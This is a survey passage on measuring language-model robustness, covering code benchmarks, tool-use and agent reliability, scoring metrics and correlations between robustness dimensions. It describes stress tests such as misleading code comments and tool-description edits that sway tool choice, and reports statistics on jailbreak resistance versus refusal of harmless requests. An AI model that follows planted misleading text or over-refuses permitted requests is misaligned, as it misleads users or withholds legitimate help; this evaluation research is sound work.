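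The reliability of this replacement also depends on the source of the questions. According to *DivLogicEval* (2025), the original ReClor draws on the GMAT and LSAT, which are American admission tests, and LogiQA on China's civil service examination. Many LSAT questions ask which option most weakens or best supports an argument. When "none of the others" replaces the best option, the second best may still weaken the argument a little, so the new answer isn't obviously right. The replacement is safest for questions like the telescope example, where a conclusion either follows or doesn't.

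*DivLogicEval* points out that common sense can help with many of these questions. For example, a model may reject an option without following the argument because it knows that imported goods are rarely all new. The benchmark's own questions use counterintuitive statements built from formal logic, so that knowledge of the world is little help.

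## Task-specific tests of code generation and tool use

A tester can score a program by running it. If a function has to pick the planet closest to the Sun from a list, a one-line solution and a twenty-line loop both pass as long as they return the right planet for every test input. The tester doesn't have to match text, which removes most of the answer-format problems of multiple-choice tests. Actions can be checked in a similar way. For example, the tester can look at the reservations database to see whether an agent booked a flight.

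A score based on running generated code against tests is only as reliable as those tests. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found only 184 of CoderEval's 230 Java tasks and 190 of its 230 Python tasks reliable enough to use.

### ReCode and the robust pass rate

In *ReCode*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) altered the prompts of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of Python problems. Each prompt has a function name and a docstring, a plain-language description that often includes examples of correct output. For edits to syntax and layout, they added the first half of a correct solution so that there was code to edit.

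| Part edited | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Description | "Write a function" | "Wrihe a function" |
| Name | find_char_long | findCharLong |
| Syntax | a for-loop | an equivalent while-loop |
| Layout | indented with spaces | indented with tabs |

There are over 30 kinds of edit. Wang and colleagues made them at random, without searching for failures, and produced five versions of each problem for each kind. If the model writes one program per version,

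robust pass rate = problems solved in every version ÷ all problems

The general formula allows for several programs per version:

RPₛ@k = mean over problems of [1 − C(n − r, k) ÷ C(n, k)]

Here s is the number of versions, n the number of programs written for each version, and k the number of attempts allowed. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The first round tests the first program for every version, the second round tests the second, and so on, and r is the number of rounds in which all s programs pass. When n and k are both 1, the formula reduces to the simple ratio.

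Suppose a model tries five versions of each of four problems and passes 5, 5, 4 and 0 of them. Its average pass rate is 14/20, or 70%, but its robust pass rate is 2/4, or 50%. If it solved three of the four original problems, its performance drop rate is (75 − 50) ÷ 75, or 33%.

The table gives results for CodeGen-16B-mono, the most accurate of the nine models tested. All nine date from 2022 or earlier, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

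| Part edited | HumanEval: clean | HumanEval: robust | MBPP: clean | MBPP: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 30.5 | 12.8 | 40.7 | 16.3 |
| Name | 30.5 | 21.3 | 40.7 | 27.9 |
| Syntax | 54.9 | 15.9 | 57.1 | 3.8 |
| Layout | 54.9 | 35.4 | 57.1 | 40.3 |

These robust rates are strict because the model has to pass all five versions of every kind of edit in a group. The description group has ten kinds of edit, or 50 versions in total. A model with an independent 98% chance of passing each version would pass all 50 only 36% of the time. Groups with more kinds of edit are therefore harder, but this can't explain why syntax edits lowered the rate more than description edits, because the syntax group has fewer kinds.

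Faulty items also matter more under worst-case scoring, since one bad version is enough to fail a problem. Five annotators compared a sample of prompts before and after editing, and a majority judged the meaning exactly preserved in 90% of cases. One synonym swap changed "string" to "chain", which is not a Python term for a string. In another case, translating a description into a second language and back produced the phrase "are different from each other are not", and InCoder-6B wrote a function that returned the opposite of the right answer. It is probably fair to count this as a failure, because the examples in the prompt still showed what the function should return.

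### Predicting what a program does

*CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can follow code, a different skill from writing it. The model reads a short Python program and predicts its output for a given input, or finds an input that would produce a given output. Of the 1,279 programs and questions, 800 are synthetic and 479 are based on people's solutions to LeetCode problems.

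Lam and colleagues ran every altered program to confirm that it still worked, which is stronger evidence of validity than a reader's opinion that two texts mean the same thing. The table shows the average drop for 17 models that predicted outputs without writing out their reasoning.

| Change to the program | Drop in points |
|---|---|
| Uninformative names for functions and variables | 4.6 |
| Conditions rewritten in a roundabout way | 1.6 |
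| Irrelevant code added | 6.5 |
| All three of these changes | 14.0 |
| Misleading comments | 13.5 |
| Misleading printed messages | 13.3 |
| A comment with a wrong hint about the output | 11.1 |

Comments don't affect what a Python program does, so a model that follows the code should ignore them. These questions are only about what the code returns, unlike debugging, where a programmer might reasonably trust a comment over the code.

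Asking the models to reason step by step cut the relative loss caused by wrong hints from 19.7% to 6.2%, but cut the loss caused by misleading printed messages only from 23.6% to 19.6%.

Wrong hints severely reduced accuracy in only one of the three reasoning models that Lam and colleagues tested, although they conclude that the hints expose a severe vulnerability in such models. On the LeetCode questions, OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 100% to 71.6% at high reasoning effort, a bigger loss than at low effort. DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.6 points and QwQ-32B lost 1.0. The hints mainly increased the computation those two used, since both wrote more than twice as much reasoning as they did without them. In one case, QwQ-32B worked out the right output, expressed doubt about it because of the hint, and wrote "Hmm" over 12,000 times.

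Misleading comments slightly raised average accuracy when the task was to find an input. Several inputs can be correct, and Lam and colleagues found that the comments sometimes led models to an easy one. *TREAT* (2025), a broader evaluation of code models, uses CodeCrash's output questions as its robustness test.

### Programs that cope with bad input

A generated program can itself be robust or fragile. For example, a function that finds the closest planet might crash on an empty list even if it is otherwise correct. In *Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-Generated Code*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) studied this problem using CoderEval's 230 Java tasks, each with a human solution from a real project. They tested four small open models, the smallest with 1.3 billion parameters and the largest with 6.7 or 7 billion.

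Their main measure compares the conditions in the two programs, such as "x > 5" in an if-statement or a loop:

relative robustness index = (shared conditions + extra conditions) ÷ conditions in the human program − 1

A negative index means that the generated program is less robust. On average, 43.1% of the programs that compiled had a negative index (35.2% in a revised version of the study), and 14.1% had a positive one.

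The shared and extra conditions together are all the conditions in the generated program, so the index is negative whenever the model wrote fewer conditions than the human did, whatever those conditions check. A program that replaces a loop with a library call could therefore count as less robust, and a useless condition can offset a missing check. Running both programs on empty lists and missing values would test robustness more directly.

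Li and colleagues also examined 400 of the lower-scoring programs by hand. About 90% of the problems were missing checks, most often for null values (variables that refer to nothing). This usefully describes common mistakes, but the percentage partly reflects how they chose the programs, because they had picked ones with too few conditions.

Where a check was missing, "if" was still among the model's three most likely next tokens in 69% of cases (63% in the revised version). Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the models recognise the need for a check. The evidence would be more convincing with a comparison to places where no check is needed, since lines of Java often start with "if" there too.

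Counting conditions isn't enough, as the paper's attempted remedy shows. Adjusting the models' token probabilities to favour "if" raised Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B's average from 1.97 to 5.40 conditions per program, far above the human average of 2.03, but the share of its programs that passed their tests fell from 39.1% to 37.0%.

### Rewording requests and adding tools

An agent uses a tool by writing a call that names a function and gives values for its parameters. In *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025) took 200 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of this skill. In one test, they used a language model to reword each request. In another, they kept the original request and added about three similar tools to the list the agent could choose from. The table shows the percentage of correct calls for four of the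 nine models tested.

| Model | Original | Reworded request | Similar tools added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.5 | 85.0 | 96.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.5 | 82.5 | 92.5 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 94.5 | 77.0 | 87.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5 | 84.5 | 89.0 |

Rewording seems to lower scores far more, but most of that drop probably comes from the scorer. The study checked the text of each call without running it. In one case, the reworded request said "Miami,FL" and agents passed on "Miami, FL". The answer key accepted "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL", but not "Miami, FL", so the scorer marked a correct call as wrong.

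Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor found that 70–90% of the errors after rewording were mismatched parameter values. If all of these were harmless, Llama 3.1 70B would have failed on about 2% to 5% of the reworded requests, compared with 3.5% of the originals. Some mismatches must be real mistakes, but the table is poor evidence that rewording confuses agents.

The smaller losses from added tools are more trustworthy. When asked for Manchester United's ranking, one agent fetched the whole league table because a new tool offered it. Faghih, Wang and colleagues found in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* that some edits to a tool's description drastically increase how often models choose it over competing tools.

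### Faulty tools

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used GAIA, a set of research and file-handling tasks, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They reworded each task five times, changed the format of the tools and their data, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. Each score is accuracy with the change divided by accuracy without it, capped at 1.

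Most models scored close to 1 when tools failed or formats changed, but rewording the requests lowered some models' scores much more. Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive. One likely reason is that an agent can try again when a failed call returns an error message, but gets no warning when it misreads a request. The cap on scores biases them downwards, because lucky runs can't offset unlucky ones, but it applies equally to faults and rewording.

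Tool failures have a larger effect in some other tests. In *AgentCE-Bench* (2026), rejecting a random 10% of calls noticeably lowered performance. An agent that needs ten calls has a 35% chance of avoiding a rejection, so the effect depends on the task's length and how well the agent retries.

*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that models such as Gemini 3 Flash often repeat an identical call after it fails or returns nothing. Retrying makes sense after a timeout, but a search that returned nothing will usually return nothing again.

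*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) combined faults with altered requests and judged success by the final state of the system, such as whether the right passenger had a confirmed booking. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original requests and 88.1% with the most heavily altered ones. The alterations included paraphrases, irrelevant details and mid-task corrections, so rewording alone may reduce success less. The benchmark also had only 20 tasks.

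### Succeeding every time

People who use an agent for refunds or bookings need it to work every time. The measure pass^k is the probability that all k trials of a task succeed. If each trial succeeds independently with probability p,

pass^k = pᵏ

If trials are independent, an agent that completes a task 80% of the time succeeds in four consecutive trials 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the time. Pass@k, a common metric in code generation, is instead the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the same agent, pass@4 is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%. Pass@k is more useful when a programmer can run the tests and keep whichever attempt works. It is less useful for tasks such as issuing refunds, where an agent can't make several attempts and keep the best one.

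If trials are independent, an agent that averages 80% across a benchmark has a pass^4 of at least 41%, but the figure can be much higher. If the agent always completes eight tasks out of ten and always fails the other two, its pass^4 is 80%. If it always completes half the tasks and completes the rest 60% of the time, its pass^4 is about 56%. Testers therefore need to repeat each task instead of raising the average to the fourth power.

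Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times and calculated

outcome consistency = mean over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is now the share of a task's runs that succeeded. The score is 1 for a task that always succeeds or always fails, 0 for one that succeeds half the time, and 0.36 for one that succeeds four times out of five. It was low for all 15 models, even though the researchers set the temperature to zero wherever they could. Random seeds had a similar effect on multiple-choice answers, but an agent also acts on its earlier choices, so one different step can change the rest of the run.

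Pass^k and the robust pass rate both require the model to succeed every time, but pass^k repeats the same input, while the robust pass rate changes it. Randomness in the model's output can lower the robust pass rate, just as it inflates the brittleness score, but ReCode avoids most of this effect by always taking the model's most likely next token.

### The model, the software or the request

A failed run doesn't by itself show what went wrong, because the request may have been ambiguous, the answer key may have been wrong, or the software connecting the model to its tools may have mishandled a call. Researchers found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. When Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26, accuracy rose and the models' confidence matched their results better, since confident correct answers were no longer marked wrong.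 Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, so the faulty tasks don't explain those weaknesses.

Even a clear request can be impossible to complete if the tools are broken. Retrying can't fix some of Gupta's faults, such as a suspended account, so an agent that gives up may be behaving sensibly. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) leaves at least one working route to the answer after every fault, and people check that the route exists, which makes a failure much easier to attribute to the agent.

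*ToolMisuseBench* (2026) makes each fault exactly repeatable, so two agents can face the same timeout at the same point. It also separates different types of fault, which helps show whether an agent wrote a bad tool call, broke a usage limit or failed to recover from an error.

An agent combines a model with surrounding software, and separating their effects requires changing one at a time. Gupta ran the same model with two agent designs. ReAct, which alternates reasoning and tool calls, recovered from 38 of 47 faults. Reflexion, which adds a step for reflecting on failures, recovered from 35 of 52. The difference could come from the software, but it is small enough that it could also easily be chance. Rabanser and colleagues used only one design per benchmark, so some of the weaknesses they found may come from the design rather than the model.

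*UniACE* (2026) runs agents in a common framework and looks for variation that comes from the tools. On BFCL's web search tasks, it found out-of-date search snippets, a site that blocked automated visitors, and search rankings that no longer matched the benchmark's expected route to the answer. The paper describes these cases as diagnostic rather than causal because it didn't remove each problem and rerun the task. A tester could do that with saved copies of the web pages, but the test would then no longer measure how the agent handles the live web.

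## How scoring choices and dimensions compare

The same answers can make a model look robust on one benchmark and fragile on another because the two benchmarks score them differently. Suppose a model answers ten questions in their clean form and in two altered versions, variants A and B.

| Question | Clean | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Right | Right | Right |
| 7 and 8 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
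| 9 and 10 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 60% |

### One set of answers under every paired score

The next table scores each variant against the clean version.

| Score | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | 0 points | 20 points |
| Performance drop rate | 0% | 25% |
| Attack success rate | 25% | 25% |
| Answers that change correctness | 4 | 2 |
| Brittleness score | 62.5% | 23.8% |

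Variant B is worse by accuracy drop, variant A is worse by brittleness score, and the two tie on attack success rate. Variant A shows no accuracy drop because the model now gets questions 7 and 8 wrong but 9 and 10 right. The attack success rate counts only the new errors, which are two out of eight, while the brittleness score also counts the new correct answers. Variant B has a lower brittleness score because the model gets questions 9 and 10 wrong in both versions, which counts as difficulty rather than brittleness.

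The model gets six of the ten questions right in all three versions, so its worst-case accuracy is 60%. Comparing the versions two at a time gives three pairs of results per question, or 30 in total. In 22 of those pairs (73%), both results are right or both are wrong. Average accuracy happens to be the same, with 22 of the 30 answers correct. The brittleness score is the wording variance (0.089) divided by the total variance (0.196), or 45%.

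Calculating SCORE's consistency rate requires the model's actual answers. In four of the 22 agreeing pairs, the model is wrong both times and may have picked different wrong options, so the consistency rate is between 60% and 73%.

The size of the reported drop also depends on how the results are summarized. Romanou and colleagues report the worst perturbation in each group, so if both variants belonged to one group, the drop reported in Brittlebench would be 20 points, while the average drop is 10.

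Readers should also check the formula behind a familiar metric name. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) prints the performance drop rate with its fraction upside down, as 1 − (clean accuracy / perturbed accuracy). For variant B that gives −33%, which would normally mean an improvement. The paper also defines the rate for each question, which would require dividing by zero for question 7. The formula is probably a misprint, and the paper's main results use a different measure.

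All these scores give each question equal weight. If questions 7 and 8 counted double, clean accuracy would be 83% and accuracy on variant A would be 67%, so variant A would show a drop of 17 points instead of none. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of reweighting on four benchmarks, including ANLI and HellaSwag, in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*. They grouped questions that the same models tended to get right or wrong, then changed how much each question counted. Scores changed by up to 10%, and some models moved by as many as five places in the ranking. The right weights depend on what a user will ask, so no single set is correct for everyone.

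### Why these results contain no distributional gap

All thirty answers come from the same ten questions, so they can't be used to measure a distributional gap, which requires questions from a second source. Variant B's 60% is accuracy on edited questions from the first source.

Suppose the tester adds ten questions from an astronomy forum and the model gets six right. If the original questions count as in-distribution, the gap is 20 points, the same as variant B's accuracy drop. But no forum question is paired with question 7, so the tester can't tell whether the model went from right to wrong on it. The tester also can't calculate attack success rate, agreement in correctness or a brittleness score, because all three require pairs.

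Pairing can also make the estimate more precise. With 1,000 questions in the same proportions as variant B, the standard error of the accuracy drop would be about 1.3 points, compared with 2.0 points for two separate sets of 1,000 questions with the same accuracies.

### How the families run their tests

The table compares the families on the choices that most affect a score.

| Family and example | Who chooses the perturbation | Fixed or fitted to each model | Validity check | Failure | Average or worst case |
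|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial items: AdvGLUE | Attack programs and human writers | Fixed, mostly after searches against BERT and RoBERTa models | Five annotators per item for most automatic attacks | Wrong label | Average over items selected for causing failures |
| Adversarial instructions: PromptRobust | Attack programs | Fitted, except for GPT-4 | Five volunteers compare a sample with the originals | Wrong or unusable answer | Average over items, under the most harmful instruction found |
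| Distributional: BOSS | Builders choose whole datasets | Fixed, partly by T5-large's failures | Relies mainly on the source datasets' labels | Wrong answer | Average for each dataset |
| Consistency: SCORE | Researchers | Fixed | The question's own text stays the same | Answers that disagree | Average agreement, plus highest and lowest accuracy |
| Sensitivity to wording: Brittlebench | Programs with set rules, and GPT-4o for paraphrases | Fixed | A model judges samples, and experts label the riskiest edits | Wrong answer | Worst perturbation in each group |
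| Task-specific, mathematics: GSM-Plus | GPT-4 | Fixed | People correct the questions and answers | Wrong answer | Average |
| Task-specific, code: ReCode | A program, at random | Fixed | Five annotators compare a sample | A program that fails its tests | Worst case over versions |

"Worst case" can apply to a whole dataset or to each question. PromptRobust searches for the one instruction that does the most harm across a dataset, whereas an attack on test items searches for the most harmful edit to each item. Suppose variant B had made the model fail questions 1 and 2 instead of 7 and 8, with 9 and 10 still wrong. An attacker who had to use one variant for every question would choose B, leaving accuracy at 60%. With the same edits and model answers, an attacker who could choose between A and B for each question would cut accuracy to 40%, because the model gets only questions 3 to 6 right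 under both variants.

A 20-point drop on one benchmark isn't directly comparable to a 20-point drop on another. Comparing dimensions requires testing many models on both benchmarks to see whether those that do well on one also do well on the other.

### Does robustness in one dimension predict another?

Yang and colleagues (2024) examined whether adversarial and out-of-distribution robustness are related in Llama 2 and Mixtral. Their adversarial tests were items from AdvGLUE++ and PromptRobust's altered instructions for SST-2. Their out-of-distribution tests were 300 Flipkart reviews and 100 medical cases from DDXPlus.

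Each model ran without help and then with two remedies. In one, the model looked for suspicious wording, cleaned it up and checked its own answer. In the other, it rewrote the input to resemble a set of examples. For each model, a line was fitted to a plot of adversarial accuracy against out-of-distribution accuracy for the three or four strategies. The relation was neutral for Llama-2-7B, negative for Llama-2-13B and positive for Mixtral 8x7B.

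The slope of this line, which they call a correlation, shows whether a remedy that helps a given model on one test also helps it on another. It doesn't show whether a model that is robust in one dimension tends to be robust in the other, which is what most readers will expect a correlation to show.

The slopes are also fragile. Yang and colleagues rescaled each benchmark so that the worst strategy scored 0 and the best scored 1. For Llama-2-13B, this gave a 6-point range on DDXPlus, or about six medical cases, the same weight as a 23-point range on PromptRobust. They acknowledge that this model's negative result came largely from one remedy, which lowered its PromptRobust accuracy from 77.4% to 58.3% but raised its Flipkart accuracy from 75.7% to 80.5%.

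One of the underlying figures also looks wrong. The published DDXPlus results list Llama-2-7B with 60% accuracy but 16% recall under the rewriting remedy. Accuracy and recall are identical in every other result on that dataset, so the accuracy was probably 16% too.

The scores without any remedy are more relevant to comparing dimensions, and they are evidence against the study's conclusion that transfer is limited.

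| Model | PromptRobust | AdvGLUE++ | Flipkart | DDXPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 70.7 | 44.1 | 71.3 | 14.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 77.4 | 50.0 | 75.7 | 21.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 80.2 | 49.6 | 80.7 | 37.0 |

The three models rank in the same order on all four tests, apart from a near-tie on AdvGLUE++. Three models are far too few to establish a correlation, and the best of them may simply be better at everything. The comparison also relies on the unchecked assumption that Flipkart and DDXPlus were new to the models. Yang and colleagues concede that Flipkart may be more familiar to Mixtral than to Llama 2.

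Deniz and colleagues made a much larger comparison, of 121 models, and found a correlation of 0.75 between adversarial and out-of-distribution scores (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.83). A correlation of 0 means the two scores have no linear relation, and 1 means they rise together along a straight line. At 0.75, one score accounts for about 56% of the variance in the other.

This correlation is good evidence that models which do well on one of these tests usually do well on the other. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar data, because the out-of-distribution test is DecodingTrust's set of edited film reviews, and film reviews are also among the five tasks in the adversarial tests. Both tests therefore use edited text, and they share some source material.

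Models that fail to give a usable answer could also raise the correlation. Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 cut Llama3.1-8B's adversarial score to almost zero and also had a large effect on its out-of-distribution score. A few models near the bottom on both tests can strengthen a correlation even if the other models' scores are barely related.

Resistance to altered wording doesn't imply resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to bypass safety training. Among the 20 models with the best overall scores, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest adversarial score (77.2) but scored only 70.3 for jailbreaks, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest adversarial score (61.6) but scored 98.5 for jailbreaks.

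Even tests within one dimension can give different results. In the jailbreak tests, the gap between a model's best and worst category averaged 47 points. Boglioni and colleagues found no stable relation between results on different out-of-distribution datasets once they controlled for in-distribution accuracy. In Brittlebench, the performance drops from word-level edits and from padding have a correlation of only about 0.37 across the eight models tested, though eight models are too few to rule out a much stronger relation or none at all.

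### How general ability can create a correlation

Two tests can be correlated because both depend on a third factor. A model that reads better will probably answer more misspelled questions and more medical questions correctly, even if the two skills have nothing else in common.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines how strongly various safety tests depend on general ability. To measure ability, the researchers took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks and found the single combination of scores that varied most across models. This combination captured 70.8% of the variance. They then compared the models' ranking by ability with their ranking on each safety test.

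| Test | Rank correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| ANLI | 0.815 |
| AdvGLUE | 0.655 |
| Unaltered GLUE tasks | 0.617 |
| AdvGLUE++ | 0.458 |
| Jailbreaks from search based on the model's internal calculations | −0.284 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −0.314 |
| Jailbreaks written and refined by a model | −0.428 |

The ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. AdvGLUE's 0.655 is about what one would expect from another ordinary benchmark, so the attacks barely changed its relation to ability. AdvGLUE++ is more weakly correlated with ability, but with 26 models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.1 to 0.7. Unreliable gold answers would also weaken its correlation with any other measure.

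If ANLI and AdvGLUE had only general ability in common, and the relations were linear, their expected correlation would be the product of their correlations with ability, 0.815 × 0.655, or about 0.53. The two benchmarks could therefore correlate fairly strongly even if there were no separate quality called robustness.

A partial correlation removes the part due to ability:

partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁g r₂g) ÷ √((1 − r₁g²)(1 − r₂g²))

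Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the two tests, and r₁g and r₂g are their correlations with ability. If the two tests behind Deniz and colleagues' 0.75 each correlated with ability at 0.8, the partial correlation would be (0.75 − 0.64) ÷ 0.36, or about 0.31. If each correlated with ability at 0.87, it would be close to zero. The 0.75 is a raw correlation, so it is consistent with both cases.

When the robustness score is accuracy on altered items, a model that falls from 90% to 70% scores higher than one that falls from 70% to 65%, despite losing four times as many points. Using accuracy drops helps, but if a model scores high by chance on the clean items, every drop measured from that score will look larger. Two drops can then be correlated just because they share a starting point. Using separate clean items for each drop removes this source of correlation.

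In 2022, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* found extremely strong correlations between accuracy and robustness across 30 models. The paper attributes this partly to measuring robustness as accuracy on lightly altered versions of the same items. Accuracy and robustness looked less closely related when edits changed the right answer. GPT-J, for example, got 55% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, but only 3.6% when it had to answer every version of a question correctly. A model that keeps giving the same answer would fail in this way.

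### Does robustness come with mastering a task?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues go further and argue that robustness emerges once a model masters a task, so researchers may need to measure robustness less. They tested nine open models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. Each question was run in 24 setups, which combined two wordings, two numbers of worked examples, two temperatures and three levels of random noise. A model counted as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer in all 24.

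Accuracy accounted for 92.4% of the variance in this measure. But that figure pools all six datasets, whose average accuracy ranged from 45% on GPQA to 97% on IMDB film reviews, so it mainly shows that models are more consistent on easy tasks than on hard ones. The more accurate of two models on the same task isn't necessarily more consistent. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, two versions of GPT-OSS differed by only one point in accuracy, but the larger gave the same answer in every setup on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%.

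As with SCORE's consistency rate, the relation between accuracy and consistency is partly arithmetic, because right answers always agree. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues try to rule this out with a random baseline. If its errors were random, a model with 97% accuracy would be right in all 24 setups about 48% of the time (0.97²⁴). Actual consistency on IMDB was between 81% and 94%.

This baseline assumes that every question is equally hard. A model that always gets 97 of 100 reviews right and always gives the same wrong answer to the other three would also have 97% accuracy, but 100% consistency. Beating the baseline therefore shows that some questions are harder than others, as expected. In practice, it may matter more that models with 95% to 97% accuracy still changed their answer at least once on 6% to 19% of the reviews.

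The relation between accuracy and robustness can even reverse when accuracy is very low. The study also uses results from ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables, which scores robustness by how little a model's score changes on each question. On ToRR's financial questions, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest accuracy of 14 models, at 4%, but the highest robustness, at 63%, since the scores of a model that is nearly always wrong can't change much.

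Romanou and colleagues conclude that robustness can't be inferred from average performance, which seems to contradict Ashury-Tahan and colleagues. The two findings are compatible if accuracy predicts which tasks a model handles consistently but is worse at predicting which of two similar models is more robust. Kodavali and Singh also found that robustness to typing errors didn't necessarily increase with a model's size. None of these studies supports skipping robustness tests when choosing between models for a particular job.

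### Claims that dimensions reinforce or undermine each other

Kumar and Mishra propose that the dimensions of robustness affect one another. They say that making a model more consistent lowers its vulnerability to attacks, and that improving its performance on unfamiliar data reduces false statements. They also suggest that enforcing consistency too rigidly could make a model less adaptable. These conjectures are plausible, but they are mostly worded with "might" and "could", and the survey gives no measurements to support them. A diagram with arrows between the dimensions makes these relations look more certain than they are.

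Testing claims about how two dimensions of robustness interact requires changing a model and measuring both before and after. *Generalized but not Robust?* (Gokhale, Mishra et al., 2022) did this by changing the training data. Adding data, either from other datasets or by generating variations, improved both out-of-distribution accuracy and adversarial robustness. This supports the claim that the two reinforce each other, at least when the change is added training data.

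Filtering the training data had less consistent effects. Earlier work found that it improved out-of-distribution accuracy in natural language inference, but Gokhale and colleagues found that it reduced out-of-distribution accuracy in question answering and image classification. A remedy that helps on one task can therefore fail on another, even within one dimension of robustness. Yang and colleagues' mixed results are consistent with this but rest on much less evidence.

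Kumar and Mishra's main example of a trade-off is that training a model to be fairer might make it worse on unfamiliar data. They cite one study of the "alignment tax", the loss of other abilities through safety training. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* instead found that fairness, accuracy and robustness rose together across models. But it scored fairness as accuracy on altered items, so general ability could explain the higher fairness scores too. Models with better fairness scores also tended to show more gender bias in the text they wrote, so whether there appears to be a trade-off depends on which kind of fairness the tester measures. Both results compare different models, so they don't show what fairness training does to a particular model.

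The clearest measured trade-off is between resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests. Deniz and colleagues scored models on both and found a correlation of −0.39 (confidence interval −0.54 to −0.20), because refusing more readily raises the first score and lowers the second. But this correlation accounts for only about 15% of the variance. GPT-5 mini, for example, scored higher than Claude 3.5 both for resisting jailbreaks (90.2 versus 70.5) and for answering harmless requests (87.9 versus 67.2).
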